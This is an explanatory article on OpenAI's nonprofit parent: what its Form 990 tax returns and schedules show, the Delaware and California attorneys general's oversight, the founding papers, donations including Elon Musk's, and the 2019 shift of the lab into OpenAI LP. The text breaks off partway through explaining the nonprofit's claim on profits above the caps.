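# OpenAI's nonprofit tax returns and its dealings with the Delaware and California attorneys general

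## What a charity's tax return and an attorney general's file can show

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity, and a charity still controls it. That charity (the nonprofit) incorporated in Delaware as OpenAI, Inc. and changed its name to the OpenAI Foundation on October 28, 2025. Since 2019 the business has been run through a group of companies under the nonprofit's control (the for-profit). At first, investors and staff could earn profits from the for-profit up to a limit, and the rest was due to the nonprofit. In October 2025 a recapitalization replaced these "capped profit" interests with ordinary shares in a new company, OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as the shareholders' interests. The nonprofit and the for-profit have quite different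 duties, so many statements about "OpenAI" are true of one and false of the other.

The nonprofit pays no federal income tax on its charitable work, and its donors can deduct their gifts. In exchange, it must file a public annual return, Form 990, and keep its assets devoted to its charitable purpose. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collects the return, and state attorneys general police the use of the assets. Both produce records, which differ considerably in what they can prove.

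### The yearly return

The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) generally require a charity to file the full form for any year in which it takes in at least $200,000 or ends with at least $500,000 in assets. The president, the treasurer or another authorized officer signs it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, declaring under penalty of perjury that it was true, correct and complete to the best of his knowledge and belief. An outside accounting firm had prepared the return, and a committee of independent directors had approved it. These are serious checks, but the nonprofit also reported that no independent accountant had audited its financial statements for the year.

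The fines for a late, incomplete or incorrect return are small. On the IRS's scale for 2025 returns, a charity with the receipts that the nonprofit reported for 2024 ($691,271) could be fined $25 a day, up to $13,000. The criminal penalties for signing a fraudulent return are heavier and include fines and prison. A charity that files no return for three consecutive years automatically loses its tax exemption.

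The law allows charities to file their tax returns long after the year has ended. A charity that keeps its books by the calendar year must file by May 15 of the following year, but it can get an automatic six-month extension, to November 15, by submitting another form, according to the IRS's *Annual exempt organization return* page. In 2025 that date fell on a Saturday, and under the IRS's *Exempt Organization Return Due Dates*, weekend deadlines, including extended ones, move to the next business day. Altman's signature on the 2024 return is dated Monday, November 17, the last day an extended return could arrive on time. The 2025 return followed much the same schedule. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report about it from December 1, 2026. Because a return can arrive about eleven months after the year ends, an event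 in January 2024 could stay out of the nonprofit's returns for more than 22 months.

The main form has twelve parts. After a summary page and the signature, the charity states the mission its governing body adopted and describes its largest programs by spending (Part III). Part IV is a checklist that determines which lettered attachments, called Schedules, the charity must add. Part VI covers governance, including how many directors are independent, whether the charity has a conflict-of-interest policy, and whether it changed its governing documents. Part VII lists every director and officer, paid or not, with separate columns for what each received from the charity and from related organizations. Parts VIII to X cover revenue, expenses and the balance sheet.

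Four of the Schedules matter most for OpenAI.

| Schedule | Who must attach it | What the filer reports |
|---|---|---|
| J (pay) | A charity whose Part VII includes a former officer or director, or anyone with more than $150,000 in total pay from the charity and its related organizations | Base pay, bonuses, deferred pay and benefits for those people; severance and equity-based pay; how the charity set its chief executive's pay |
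| L (deals with insiders) | A charity that had a reportable dealing with an officer, director, founder, major donor, one of their relatives or a company they control | Loans, grants, business deals, and "excess benefit" transactions, in which an insider gets more than the charity gets back |
| O (explanations) | Every filer | Written answers that do not fit in a box, such as how the board reviews the return or enforces its conflict policy |
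| R (related organizations) | A charity that controls, is under the control of, or shares control with another organization | Each one's name, activity, legal home and direct controlling entity; shares of income and assets; dealings between it and the charity |

According to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, a charity must list second- and third-tier subsidiaries on Schedule R if it controls them indirectly. OpenAI's Schedule R for 2024 therefore includes a holding company in San Francisco and corporations in Dublin, Singapore and Tokyo, most of them several tiers below the nonprofit. It has no figures for the subsidiaries' income or assets.

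### Papers that anyone may inspect

Federal law gives the public a right to see an exact copy of a charity's tax return, with all its schedules and attachments. The public can also see Form 1023, the application in which a new charity describes its plans to the IRS and asks for recognition as tax-exempt. According to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* page, this right includes the application's supporting documents and the letters the IRS sent about it. OpenAI's application therefore gives the public a statement of purpose written before OpenAI had a business to protect.

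The public's right to inspect a charity's filings is limited. A charity may withhold its donors' names and addresses, unless it is a private foundation. It has to provide each return for only three years after the filing date or the due date, including any extension, whichever is later, so OpenAI's nonprofit itself has not had to provide its earliest returns for years. These rules also don't require a charity to provide its current bylaws, conflict-of-interest policy or financial statements, unless they were part of a filing. On Form 990, the charity only has to describe whether and how it made them available.

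Public archives matter because the charity's duty to disclose its returns expires. The IRS's online database, Tax Exempt Organization Search, has returns that the agency received in 2017 or later and letters recognizing an exemption from 2014 on, according to the agency's page *Exempt organizations public disclosure*. Anyone who wants a Form 1023 has to request it from the agency on Form 4506-B. The news organization ProPublica also keeps a free archive. Its page for the nonprofit, *Openai Inc*, has figures from every return from 2016 to 2024, though ProPublica cautions that amended returns may be missing. California's attorney general runs a public database of the reports that charities file with that state.

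### Public charity or private foundation

Every organization in OpenAI's tax category, section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, is either a public charity or a private foundation. The IRS's *EO operational requirements* page distinguishes the two mainly by public involvement. A public charity gets a larger share of its money from the general public or government, while a private foundation is typically controlled by a family or small group and funded by a few large gifts and investment income. An organization is classified as a private foundation unless it fits one of the exceptions in the code.

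The nonprofit claims an exception that rests on arithmetic. Over five years, at least a third of its support must count as public:

public support percentage = (contributions − excess gifts) ÷ total support

"Excess gifts" are the part of any one giver's contributions above 2 percent of total support, except that gifts from government bodies and other publicly supported charities count in full. For 2020 to 2024 the nonprofit reported contributions of $7,693,730, no excess gifts and total support of $8,868,826, so contributions made up 86.75 percent of total support. Two percent of total support is about $177,000. Either no private giver gave more than that over the five years, or those who gave more were themselves publicly supported charities or government bodies, and the return does not show which.

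The nonprofit passed the public support test comfortably, but on very small sums for an organization that controls OpenAI. Interest and dividends count in the denominator of the fraction but not the numerator, and gains from selling shares count in neither. The percentage fell from 98.78 a year earlier because the nonprofit took in $686,838 of investment income in 2024 and only $4,433 of contributions. If it came to rely on dividends from the for-profit, it could fail the test and would need another way to qualify as a public charity.

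A charity that fails to qualify as a public charity is treated as a private foundation. Private foundations pay tax on their net investment income and face strict limits on dealings with insiders, minimum yearly payouts and caps on how much of a business they may own, according to IRS guidance for new charities. The ownership cap would be the hardest rule to meet for a charity whose main activity is controlling a company. The cap is generally 20 percent of a company's voting stock, including shares held by the foundation's insiders, according to an IRS page that Longterm Wiki summarizes. A private foundation also files a different return, Form 990-PF, and cannot keep its donors' names private.

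### Where the return stops

The figures on a Form 990 cover the organization that files it. The IRS generally bars a charity from including a separate organization, with its own tax number, in a "consolidated" return. But if a charity wholly owns a limited liability company that tax law doesn't treat as a separate entity, it must report that company's income and assets as its own. It must also report its share of any partnership's income and assets. The nonprofit has one such company, OpenAI GP LLC, which sits above three partnerships. Some of the business's finances could therefore in principle have appeared on the 2024 return, but none did. OpenAI reported that the nonprofit received no allocation of income or loss that year, and said on Schedule O that the subsidiaries' activities "would not flow through" to the charity.

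In its return for 2024, the nonprofit described accomplishments of the whole enterprise but reported only the charity's own expenses. The program accomplishments it listed included early work on the video model Sora and the free release of the o1-mini model, both products of the for-profit. The program expenses listed beside them totaled $7,672,066, of which $7,610,333 went to universities and other outside groups as grants. These figures therefore don't show what it costs to build a frontier model.

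The balance sheet can understate what a charity owns, because the charity may carry an asset at book value, which usually starts from what it paid and can be far below what a buyer would pay now. At the end of 2024 the nonprofit reported total assets of $14,665,036, nearly all of it cash, and entered zero on each of the lines for investments. Yet on Schedule R of the same return it described a small investment interest in the for-profit and a right to all the profits above the caps. A year later its holdings in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The recapitalization happened between those dates, so the later figure values a different legal claim. The earlier claim was surely worth something, but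 the return didn't show how much.

A return also describes a past year, so it can be out of date by the time it is filed. OpenAI's nonprofit filed its 2024 return under its new name almost three weeks after the recapitalization, and Schedule R still describes the for-profit, in the present tense, as having a capped-profit structure. That was correct for 2024, but it would have misled anyone using the return in November 2025 to learn how OpenAI then worked. A return also doesn't bind the charity to act in a particular way the following year.

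A post on OpenAI's website doesn't have these limits. It can cover the for-profit, come out the same day and describe plans. But nobody signs it under penalty of perjury, no rule sets when it must come out or what it must cover, and the company can rewrite it without telling anyone, though laws against fraud and deceptive advertising still apply. To correct a return, a charity must file a complete new one, mark it as amended and list the changed parts on Schedule O. Where a post and a return cover the same fact, the return is usually the better evidence. But much of what people want to know about OpenAI concerns the for-profit, which has no public return.

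### Why the attorneys general

If a company's directors waste its money, the shareholders can sue. A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are usually too many and too loosely defined to go to court. Traditionally, a donor who makes an outright gift has no more right than a stranger to sue over its use, because the donor no longer owns the money. Ordinary citizens have no special stake that would let them sue, and courts have also worried that charities would spend their funds on lawyers if any member of the public could sue them. So the law relies on the state attorney general to sue on the public's behalf. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity".

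There are exceptions. A director can generally sue to protect the charity. In some circumstances, so can a member, or a donor who attached conditions to the gift and kept a right to enforce them. California's attorney general can also authorize a private person, called a relator, to sue in the state's name. At OpenAI, the first two exceptions cover the same people, because the nonprofit's Schedule O for 2024 says that its members are its directors and that they elect the directors. The nonprofit had nine directors at the end of that year.

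Delaware has authority over OpenAI's nonprofit because it is incorporated there. Delaware law governs its charter and its directors' duties, and the state's attorney general can take a breach of those duties to the Court of Chancery. California has authority because its charity-supervision statute covers out-of-state corporations that do business or hold charitable assets in California. These corporations must register with the attorney general and report every year, and the attorney general can demand their records and sue if they divert charitable assets from their purpose. Roughly, Delaware has the stronger authority over whether OpenAI's directors acted properly, and California over what happened to the assets in its territory, though in practice the two overlap heavily. Neither office can waive the other's powers, which is why there were two agreements in October 2025, one with each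 office.

An attorney general can ask for documents that a tax return doesn't include, such as the contracts, board papers and valuations of both the nonprofit and the for-profit, and can hire people to study them. Delaware retained its own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze OpenAI's proposal. An attorney general can also obtain promises about future conduct, which no return contains. Public-records laws in both states shield much of an investigative file, so outsiders mostly see what the office or the company chooses to publish, such as a letter, a press release or a signed agreement. An attorney general's decision not to oppose a transaction is a judgment about the transaction and its terms, and does not certify that what the company told the public along the way was accurate.

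## 2015 to 2018: the founding papers and the donations

OpenAI's nonprofit was formed on December 8, 2015, when Jonathan Levy, later its secretary and treasurer, filed a certificate of incorporation in Delaware. The certificate carries more legal weight than anything OpenAI has published about itself, because it sets the purpose that the attorneys general enforce. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes a required copy of the original certificate, along with the nonprofit's first bylaws and the IRS letter granting its tax exemption.

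Most of the certificate is standard language for charities, and only the third of its eight articles concerns AI. That article gives the specific purpose as "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence", and adds that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The words "seek to" and "when applicable" leave the decision to open source almost entirely to the board, so it would be hard to argue that the certificate obliged OpenAI to publish its models.

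The language on money is much stricter. The corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person", and its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes. None of its income or assets may benefit a director, an officer or any other private person. If it dissolves, whatever is left must go to another tax-exempt charity or to a government. A charity with clauses like these can still pay reasonable salaries or own a company, but insiders can't simply take its assets.

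The certificate rules out members, but the bylaws, which took effect on January 4, 2016, make the directors the members and give them, as members, the sole right to elect and remove directors and to amend the bylaws. OpenAI reported having no members in its 2018 return, according to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, which republishes the returns as data, but by 2024 it was reporting that its directors were its members. The discrepancy probably never mattered much, since the same few people held the votes either way and chose their own successors.

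OpenAI has since changed the purpose clause. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, an appeal to the two attorneys general against the restructuring, quotes an amended certificate dated April 23, 2020, which gives the purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". (OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.) The amended certificate kept the ban on private gain. The new purpose is an outcome rather than an activity, which makes it harder to tell when the charity has strayed from it. In its returns for 2016 and 2018, OpenAI reported no significant changes to its governing documents.

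### What OpenAI told the IRS and California

OpenAI applied for tax exemption on September 1, 2016, and the IRS granted it on November 3, effective from the day of incorporation. OpenAI's answers on the application, Form 1023, were much more definite than its certificate of incorporation. The Associated Press got a copy from OpenAI and described it in *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, published by ABC News. OpenAI told the IRS that it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment" and had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit organizations. It promised to make its research freely available and share its software under open-source licenses, and it intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed. Its research plans included a robot for housework, an agent that could solve many different games,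 and a system that could follow complex instructions in natural language, much as ChatGPT does.

A charity may change its plans if it reports the change on its later returns, so OpenAI's application isn't false just because OpenAI later sold products and took on for-profit partners. Andrew Steinberg, a nonprofit lawyer at the firm Venable, told the Associated Press that OpenAI had reported its changes and that its application looked typical. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson for OpenAI, said its missions and goals had stayed constant while its way of pursuing them had evolved.

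It is less clear that the answers were complete when OpenAI gave them. Those about commercial products may well have been, since by OpenAI's account its founders decided on a for-profit only in late 2017. There is more reason to doubt that those about openness were complete. In a March post about its dispute with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and a founding director, OpenAI (2024) released a January 2016 email to Musk from Ilya Sutskever, its research director. Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". Eight months later, OpenAI told the IRS that regularly sharing its research was central to its mission. Sutskever was writing about a later stage, so both statements could be sincere, but OpenAI described only the earlier stage to the IRS.

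OpenAI registered late in California. A charity must register there within thirty days of receiving assets. OpenAI said it first received assets on January 7, 2016, but the attorney general's office stamped its registration August 28, 2017, more than eighteen months after the deadline. Registrants are also asked for a copy of Form 1023, but the lawyers' cover letter doesn't list one among the enclosures, so California may not have had the statement about commercial products on file. The state did have OpenAI's statement that it "wants to openly share its plans and capabilities along the way". The mission statement on OpenAI's 2016 return includes a slightly altered version of those words, but the one on its 2018 return doesn't.

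### A billion dollars pledged, $138 million received

When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it named backers including Altman, Musk, co-founder Greg Brockman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon. "In total, these funders have committed $1 billion," it wrote, as quoted in TechCrunch's *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* (2023). OpenAI added that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. Its tax returns show how much of the money arrived, and the yearly figures below are from ProPublica.

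| Year | Contributions | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13,784,637 | $13,784,637 |
| 2017 | $33,228,555 | $47,013,192 |
| 2018 | $49,917,797 | $96,930,989 |
| 2019 | $33,580,000 | $130,510,989 |
| 2020 | $2,661,461 | $133,172,450 |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $133,175,516 |
| 2022 | $1,611 | $133,177,127 |
| 2023 | $5,023,159 | $138,200,286 |
| 2024 | $4,433 | $138,204,719 |

The nonprofit had received about 13 percent of the pledged $1 billion by the end of 2019 and only about 14 percent by the end of 2024, so delay alone does not explain the shortfall.

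The total is more reliable than the split between years. In its *Schedule O* for 2018, OpenAI's nonprofit explained that it had received a pledge of $20 million in 2017 and the money in 2018. It counted the gift in 2018 for tax purposes and in 2017 in its financial statements. Counting the gift in 2017 would make contributions about $53 million that year and $30 million in 2018. Donations would then have fallen sharply in 2018, the year Musk left the board, instead of rising by half.

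That note is also evidence about whether the $1 billion was a binding promise. Accountants generally book an unconditional promise as revenue when the donor makes it, before any cash arrives. In 2018 the revenue in OpenAI's audited statements and the revenue on its return differed by exactly this $20 million, so the auditors don't seem to have counted any other new unpaid promise that year. The balance sheets in the 2016 and 2018 returns show zero on the line for pledges. Binding promises of $1 billion from the founders would probably have left more of a trace. The evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenAI also left the unpaid $20 million off its 2017 balance sheet, and it reported no audited statements for 2016.

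The founders' emails help explain why the pledge was weak. According to OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, and Musk told them to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless". Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) gives a longer text, in which Musk says "This is real" and offers to cover whatever others don't give. So a large part of the billion depended on Musk's offer to cover a shortfall of unknown size. Altman seems to have counted on much less. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* describes text messages from 2015 in which he asked Musk for $30 million over five years. OpenAI's public statement that "these funders" had committed the whole sum made the pledge sound firmer than the emails support.

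OpenAI's later totals are closer to its tax returns. In a December post on its structure, OpenAI (2024) put its cash donations at $137 million. The returns through 2023 add up to $138.2 million, less than 1 percent more. That sum includes some gifts that were plainly not cash, namely $600,000 of intellectual property in 2018 and Tesla cars and upgrades worth $262,400 over two years. Subtracting those leaves $137.3 million. OpenAI may have reached its figure this way, counting as cash a gift of $5,005,426 in publicly traded shares and a loan that Altman forgave, but this is a guess.

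OpenAI listed a $10 million loan from Altman among its assets on Form 1023, but TechCrunch found that he lent $3.75 million and then forgave it with interest, a gift of $3,784,637. According to Siviq, the interest expense in the 2016 return was $34,637, exactly the difference between the gift and the $3.75 million loan. The nonprofit had no loans on its balance sheet at the end of that year, so it had either repaid the other $6.25 million or never drawn it.

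In the same December post, OpenAI also said it had received computing credits and discounts worth $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. These amounts can't be checked against the returns, because charities leave donated services out of contributions on Form 990 and discounts only reduce the expenses they report. OpenAI's minimum figures, if accurate, bring its total support to about $239 million, still less than a quarter of the billion.

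### How much Elon Musk gave

The amount Musk says he donated to OpenAI has fallen by more than half. In March 2023 he tweeted about "a non-profit to which I donated ~$100M", Fortune (2023) reported. In a CNBC interview that May, he said he wasn't sure of the exact number but that it was "on the order of $50 million". At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, he said he had contributed $38 million and conceded that he had spoken of committing up to a billion dollars, according to TechYes' *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026). He said he gave less because he had lost faith in OpenAI's mission.

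The nonprofit's public returns don't show which figure is right, because they omit donors' names. Even an unredacted copy of Schedule B, which lists a charity's large donors, might not have helped much, because Musk gave largely through other charities. Until the IRS recognized OpenAI's tax exemption, he gave to YC.org, a nonprofit associated with Altman that served as OpenAI's fiscal sponsor, meaning it collected gifts for OpenAI and passed them on. Afterwards he used donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a large charity where the donor gives up ownership of the money and then recommends where it should go. In both arrangements the intermediary makes the gift to OpenAI, so OpenAI could have listed the intermediary instead of Musk.

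Intermediary charities must also list their larger grants on their own tax returns. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, lists a grant of $16,028,500 from YC.org to OpenAI in 2017. TechCrunch used entries like this to find that the Musk Foundation gave YC.org $10 million in 2016 and that YC.org gave OpenAI the same amount. According to a financial statement YC.org filed in California, one contributor provided $15 million of its $16.6 million in revenue that year. That contributor was very probably Musk, and the other $5 million probably reached OpenAI in 2017. With the Tesla cars, this would bring his total to about $15 million.

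The Musk Foundation put $18.7 million into a donor-advised fund at Fidelity in 2017 and 2018. Fidelity's fund gave OpenAI $7.8 million between 2018 and 2020, but the fund has many donors, and no public filing shows whether any of that money came from the Musk Foundation. TechCrunch therefore calculated the most Musk could have given. It subtracted the $75.8 million in gifts it could attribute to others from the $133.2 million that OpenAI had received through 2021. That left $57.4 million, which Musk could have given only if several other backers who would not disclose their gifts had given nothing.

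The method is rough, because TechCrunch dates a $30 million gift from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and a $10 million installment from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to 2019, yet together they exceed the contributions the nonprofit reported for that year. But a payment that arrived in a neighboring year would not change the upper limit, which was low enough to rule out $100 million.

Only OpenAI or a court could produce the records needed to narrow the range. In its March 2024 post, OpenAI said it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. A federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, considered "over $44 million" in donations when she refused Musk a preliminary injunction, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025). In her later summary judgment order, available on FindLaw, she put the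 total at about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent from September 2016 to September 2020.

The $38 million figure is the best supported, because it comes with a breakdown and citations to exhibits, and Musk gave the same number on the stand. It is about 28 percent of OpenAI's $137 million, which fits OpenAI's statement that less than a third came from him. Without the rent, about $25 million remains, or five quarterly payments, which is consistent with OpenAI's account that he withheld funding in late 2017 and that Hoffman stepped in to cover salaries and operations. The nonprofit owed insiders $3,006,575 at the end of 2017 and nothing a year later. But the rent money covered a period that extended more than two years past Musk's resignation in February 2018, so reports that his donations ended when he left are not quite right.

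In 2025, the judge called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. The jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

### What the donations paid for

For three years the nonprofit itself ran the laboratory, so its returns show what OpenAI's research cost. The staff figures below cover salaries, benefits and payroll taxes. The 2017 cloud figure comes from TechCrunch, and the rest come from the returns.

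| Year | Total expenses | Staff | Cloud computing | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $11,237,676 | $7,056,443 (63%) | $2,329,935 (21%) | $1,851,298 (16%) |
| 2017 | $28,668,228 | $15,775,142 (55%) | about $7.9 million (28%) | about $5.0 million (17%) |
| 2018 | $51,549,009 | $15,406,921 (30%) | $30,574,302 (59%) | $5,567,786 (11%) |

OpenAI spent most of its money on staff in 2016, with a few researchers earning a large part of the payroll, but by 2018 it was spending most of its money on computing. Cloud spending grew thirteenfold over those two years, and the 2018 cloud bill was larger than the nonprofit's total spending in 2017. Staff costs slightly more than doubled between 2016 and 2017, then dipped. The cloud figures are a lower limit on how much computing OpenAI used, since they leave out whatever it got free or at a discount.

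The nonprofit's certificate gave its purpose as funding research, but it made no grants in 2016 or 2018 and did the research itself. In its 2016 return, it listed the launch of OpenAI Gym, a toolkit for training AI agents, and "nearly half a dozen" papers among its accomplishments. For 2018, it listed a robot hand that could manipulate objects and a system that beat a team of strong players at the video game Dota 2.

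Donations could not keep up with spending for long. From 2016 to 2018 the nonprofit took in $96.9 million in contributions and spent $91.5 million. According to TechCrunch, it agreed in February 2018 to spend at least $63 million on Google's cloud over two years, more than it had ever raised in a single year. It ended 2018 with $18.9 million in its main cash accounts and $23.8 million in liabilities. Its net assets had fallen to $2,172,385, about two weeks of spending at that year's rate.

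## 2019 to 2022: the business leaves the charity's return

Donations of $30 million to $50 million a year could not pay for the computing OpenAI wanted. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a new company, OpenAI LP, and said it would need to invest "billions of dollars in upcoming years" in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers. It knew of no legal structure that would let it raise so much and still serve its mission, so it designed OpenAI LP as a "capped-profit" company. The laboratory moved into the new company, and the nonprofit's tax returns shrank.

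| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Of which grants | Of which staff | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $49,968,631 | $51,549,009 | none | $15,406,921 | $2,172,385 |
| 2019 | $31,932,729 | $3,332,917 | $150,000 | $615,645 | $30,772,197 |
| 2020 | $3,481,784 | $12,990,543 | $10,250,005 | $881,719 | $21,263,438 |
| 2021 | $11,728 | $1,389,564 | $75,000 | $327,614 | $19,885,602 |
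| 2022 | $44,485 | $1,294,149 | $363,333 | $129,205 | $18,635,938 |

The nonprofit's expenses fell by 94 percent in 2019, then rose in 2020 almost entirely because of one grant. Its reported spending on cloud computing fell even further, from $30.6 million in 2018 to $51,337 in 2020, the year OpenAI introduced its language model GPT-3. Someone had donated computing services worth exactly that amount, so the nonprofit apparently paid nothing for computing in 2020.

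### The odd lines of 2019

In the 2019 figures on ProPublica, two lines that are normally positive are negative. "Other salaries and wages", which covers staff who aren't officers, is minus $1,264,221, and "other revenue" is minus $2,647,271. The figures also include a suspiciously round $1,000,000 of rental income.

The nonprofit did pay people that year, including $891,907 to the five highest-paid staff who weren't officers, so something must have reduced the salary line by roughly $2.2 million or more. The likely cause is repayment by OpenAI LP for staff still on the nonprofit's payroll.

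The 2020 return supports this. OpenAI reported that OpenAI LP reimbursed the nonprofit $3,887,133 that year, exactly the sum of the $3,195,448 listed for shared facilities and the $691,685 listed for shared employees. None of this money is in the nonprofit's revenue, and it exceeds all the expenses the nonprofit reported that year apart from grants ($2,740,538). So the nonprofit almost certainly subtracted the reimbursements from its expenses before reporting them. It probably did the same in 2019, but subtracted the whole reimbursement from the salary line, including the part that covered benefits and payroll taxes. Benefits and payroll taxes came to about $1.6 million, which is why total staff costs were still positive.

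The negative revenue, minus $2,647,271, is harder to explain. The nonprofit's net assets rose in 2019 by exactly its reported surplus, $28,599,812, so any gain or loss from moving the laboratory must be in that year's revenue and expenses. The negative revenue is the obvious candidate, and it could have arisen in two ways. The nonprofit may have given OpenAI LP assets that were worth $2.6 million more on its books than the debts that went with them, and recorded the difference as a loss. Or it may have received a stake in the partnership for those assets and reported its share of the partnership's early losses until the stake was down to zero. Either way, the book value of what moved was probably a few million dollars.

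That sum is a poor measure of what the laboratory was worth. Under accounting rules, an organization generally records research as an expense in the year it pays for it. The nonprofit had spent $91.5 million between 2016 and 2018, mostly on research. The resulting code, know-how and trained staff would barely have appeared on its balance sheet, so it could hand them all over with little effect on its return.

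The nonprofit's debts also fell, from $23,753,896 at the end of 2018 to $267,941 a year later. It started 2019 with $18.9 million in its main cash accounts and reported $33.6 million in gifts and little spending, but it had only $28.8 million in cash at the end of the year. Roughly $20 million must have gone to creditors, or to OpenAI LP along with the debts, so the partnership can't simply have taken over the debts for free.

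The $1,000,000 in rent that the nonprofit received in 2019 may have come from a tenant other than OpenAI LP. The nonprofit reported another $515,000 of rent in 2020, but on Schedule R it answered "No" when asked whether it had leased anything to a related organization. If that answer was right, an outsider paid the 2020 rent and may have paid the 2019 rent too. The nonprofit had collected a little rent as early as 2016, before it had any partnership.

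Elon Musk donated $12.7 million for office rent over the four years to September 2020, an average of about $3.2 million a year. OpenAI LP's share of the facilities cost almost the same amount in 2020, and the partnership repaid the nonprofit in full. This could be a coincidence, but it suggests that, at least in 2020, the partnership wasn't using offices at a donor's expense.

### What Schedule R shows, year by year

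OpenAI built the new structure around a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners invest and share the profits but have little say in management. The nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, the general partner of OpenAI LP. OpenAI LP controlled OpenAI LLC, a company that pays tax as a corporation. The nonprofit could therefore control the business without owning much of it.

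OpenAI's *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022), the Schedule R for 2021, lists the same three companies as the 2020 schedule. A fourth, Aestas L.P., appears in the 2022 return.

| Year | Companies listed, with the direct controller of each | Dealings with OpenAI LP |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | OpenAI GP LLC (the nonprofit); OpenAI LP (OpenAI GP LLC); OpenAI LLC (OpenAI LP) | Sale of assets to it, $208,690; shared facilities, $3,195,448; shared employees, $691,685; reimbursement from it, $3,887,133 |
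| 2021 | The same three | Shared facilities, $3,593,788; shared employees, $211,009; reimbursement from it, $228,827 |
| 2022 | The same three, plus Aestas L.P. (OpenAI GP LLC) | Lease of facilities or other assets to it, $3,752,097; shared facilities, $421,900; reimbursement from it, $4,113,078 |

In 2020 and 2021 the nonprofit reported no dividends from related organizations, and no loans, gifts or capital contributions to or from them. The dealings it reported with the business it controlled were mostly shared offices and a few shared employees. The schedule of transactions with related organizations doesn't include the money investors put into OpenAI LP, because that money never passed through the nonprofit.

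In 2020, the nonprofit sold OpenAI LP assets for $208,690, which it described as their fair market value. It reported the entire price as a gain, so the assets' book value had been zero.

OpenAI described the transfer of assets inconsistently in its 2020 return. On Schedule O it said that the nonprofit "contributed assets to OpenAI, LP", but on Schedule R it answered "No" to the question about capital contributions to related organizations that year. The Schedule O note may refer to the original transfer in 2019. OpenAI left the sentence about contributed assets out of the 2021 note.

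In 2021 the nonprofit reported sharing $3.8 million worth of facilities and employees with OpenAI LP but receiving only $228,827 in reimbursement. It can't have covered the rest itself, because its total expenses that year were $1,389,564. Perhaps OpenAI LP paid the landlord directly. In 2022 the nonprofit reported most of the facilities as a lease, and the reimbursement rose again to nearly the full amount. But it reported no rental income, which suggests that it was still subtracting the payments from its costs.

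It isn't clear why Aestas L.P. appears only in 2022. Its federal tax number, 83-1969811, is close to OpenAI LP's, 83-1960637. The IRS tends to assign these numbers in rough sequence, so the two partnerships may well have registered at about the same time, years before the nonprofit listed Aestas. The earlier schedules were incomplete if OpenAI GP LLC controlled Aestas all along, but correct if Aestas came under the nonprofit's control later.

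The nonprofit named California and Delaware as the states where it had to file a copy of its 2020 return, so regulators in both states should have had this outline of the structure about four years before they agreed to the restructuring.

### Control and future profits, at a book value of zero

Schedule R has columns for the filer's share of each partnership's income and assets. The nonprofit left them blank for OpenAI LP in 2020 and 2021. In 2022 it entered zero in both columns for OpenAI LP and Aestas, and mentioned on Schedule O that it had a partnership interest in OpenAI LP. It described that interest most fully in the 2024 return, saying that it had a small investment interest and a right to all the profits above the caps, but was allocated no income or loss.

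The balance sheets fit this description. At the end of 2020, the nonprofit had $19.9 million in cash and savings and entered zero on all three lines for investments. Any value it recorded for its stake in the partnership would therefore have been in "other assets", which totaled $987,414 and included everything else without its own line.

The nonprofit had two valuable rights, control and a claim on future profits, and each was missing from its balance sheet for a different reason. It held control through OpenAI GP LLC, a general partner that managed the partnership. The power to appoint managers can be worth a great deal, but accountants don't usually book it as a separate asset when the owner has paid nothing for it. They normally reflect control by adding the subsidiary's accounts to the parent's in consolidated statements for the whole group. The nonprofit's 2020 return shows that an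 independent accountant had audited consolidated statements that included the nonprofit, but the Form 990 itself covered only the nonprofit.

The claim on profits depended on a threshold. Leaving aside the small investment interest, it worked like this:

nonprofit's share = total paid out − total of everyone else's caps (or zero, if the caps are higher)

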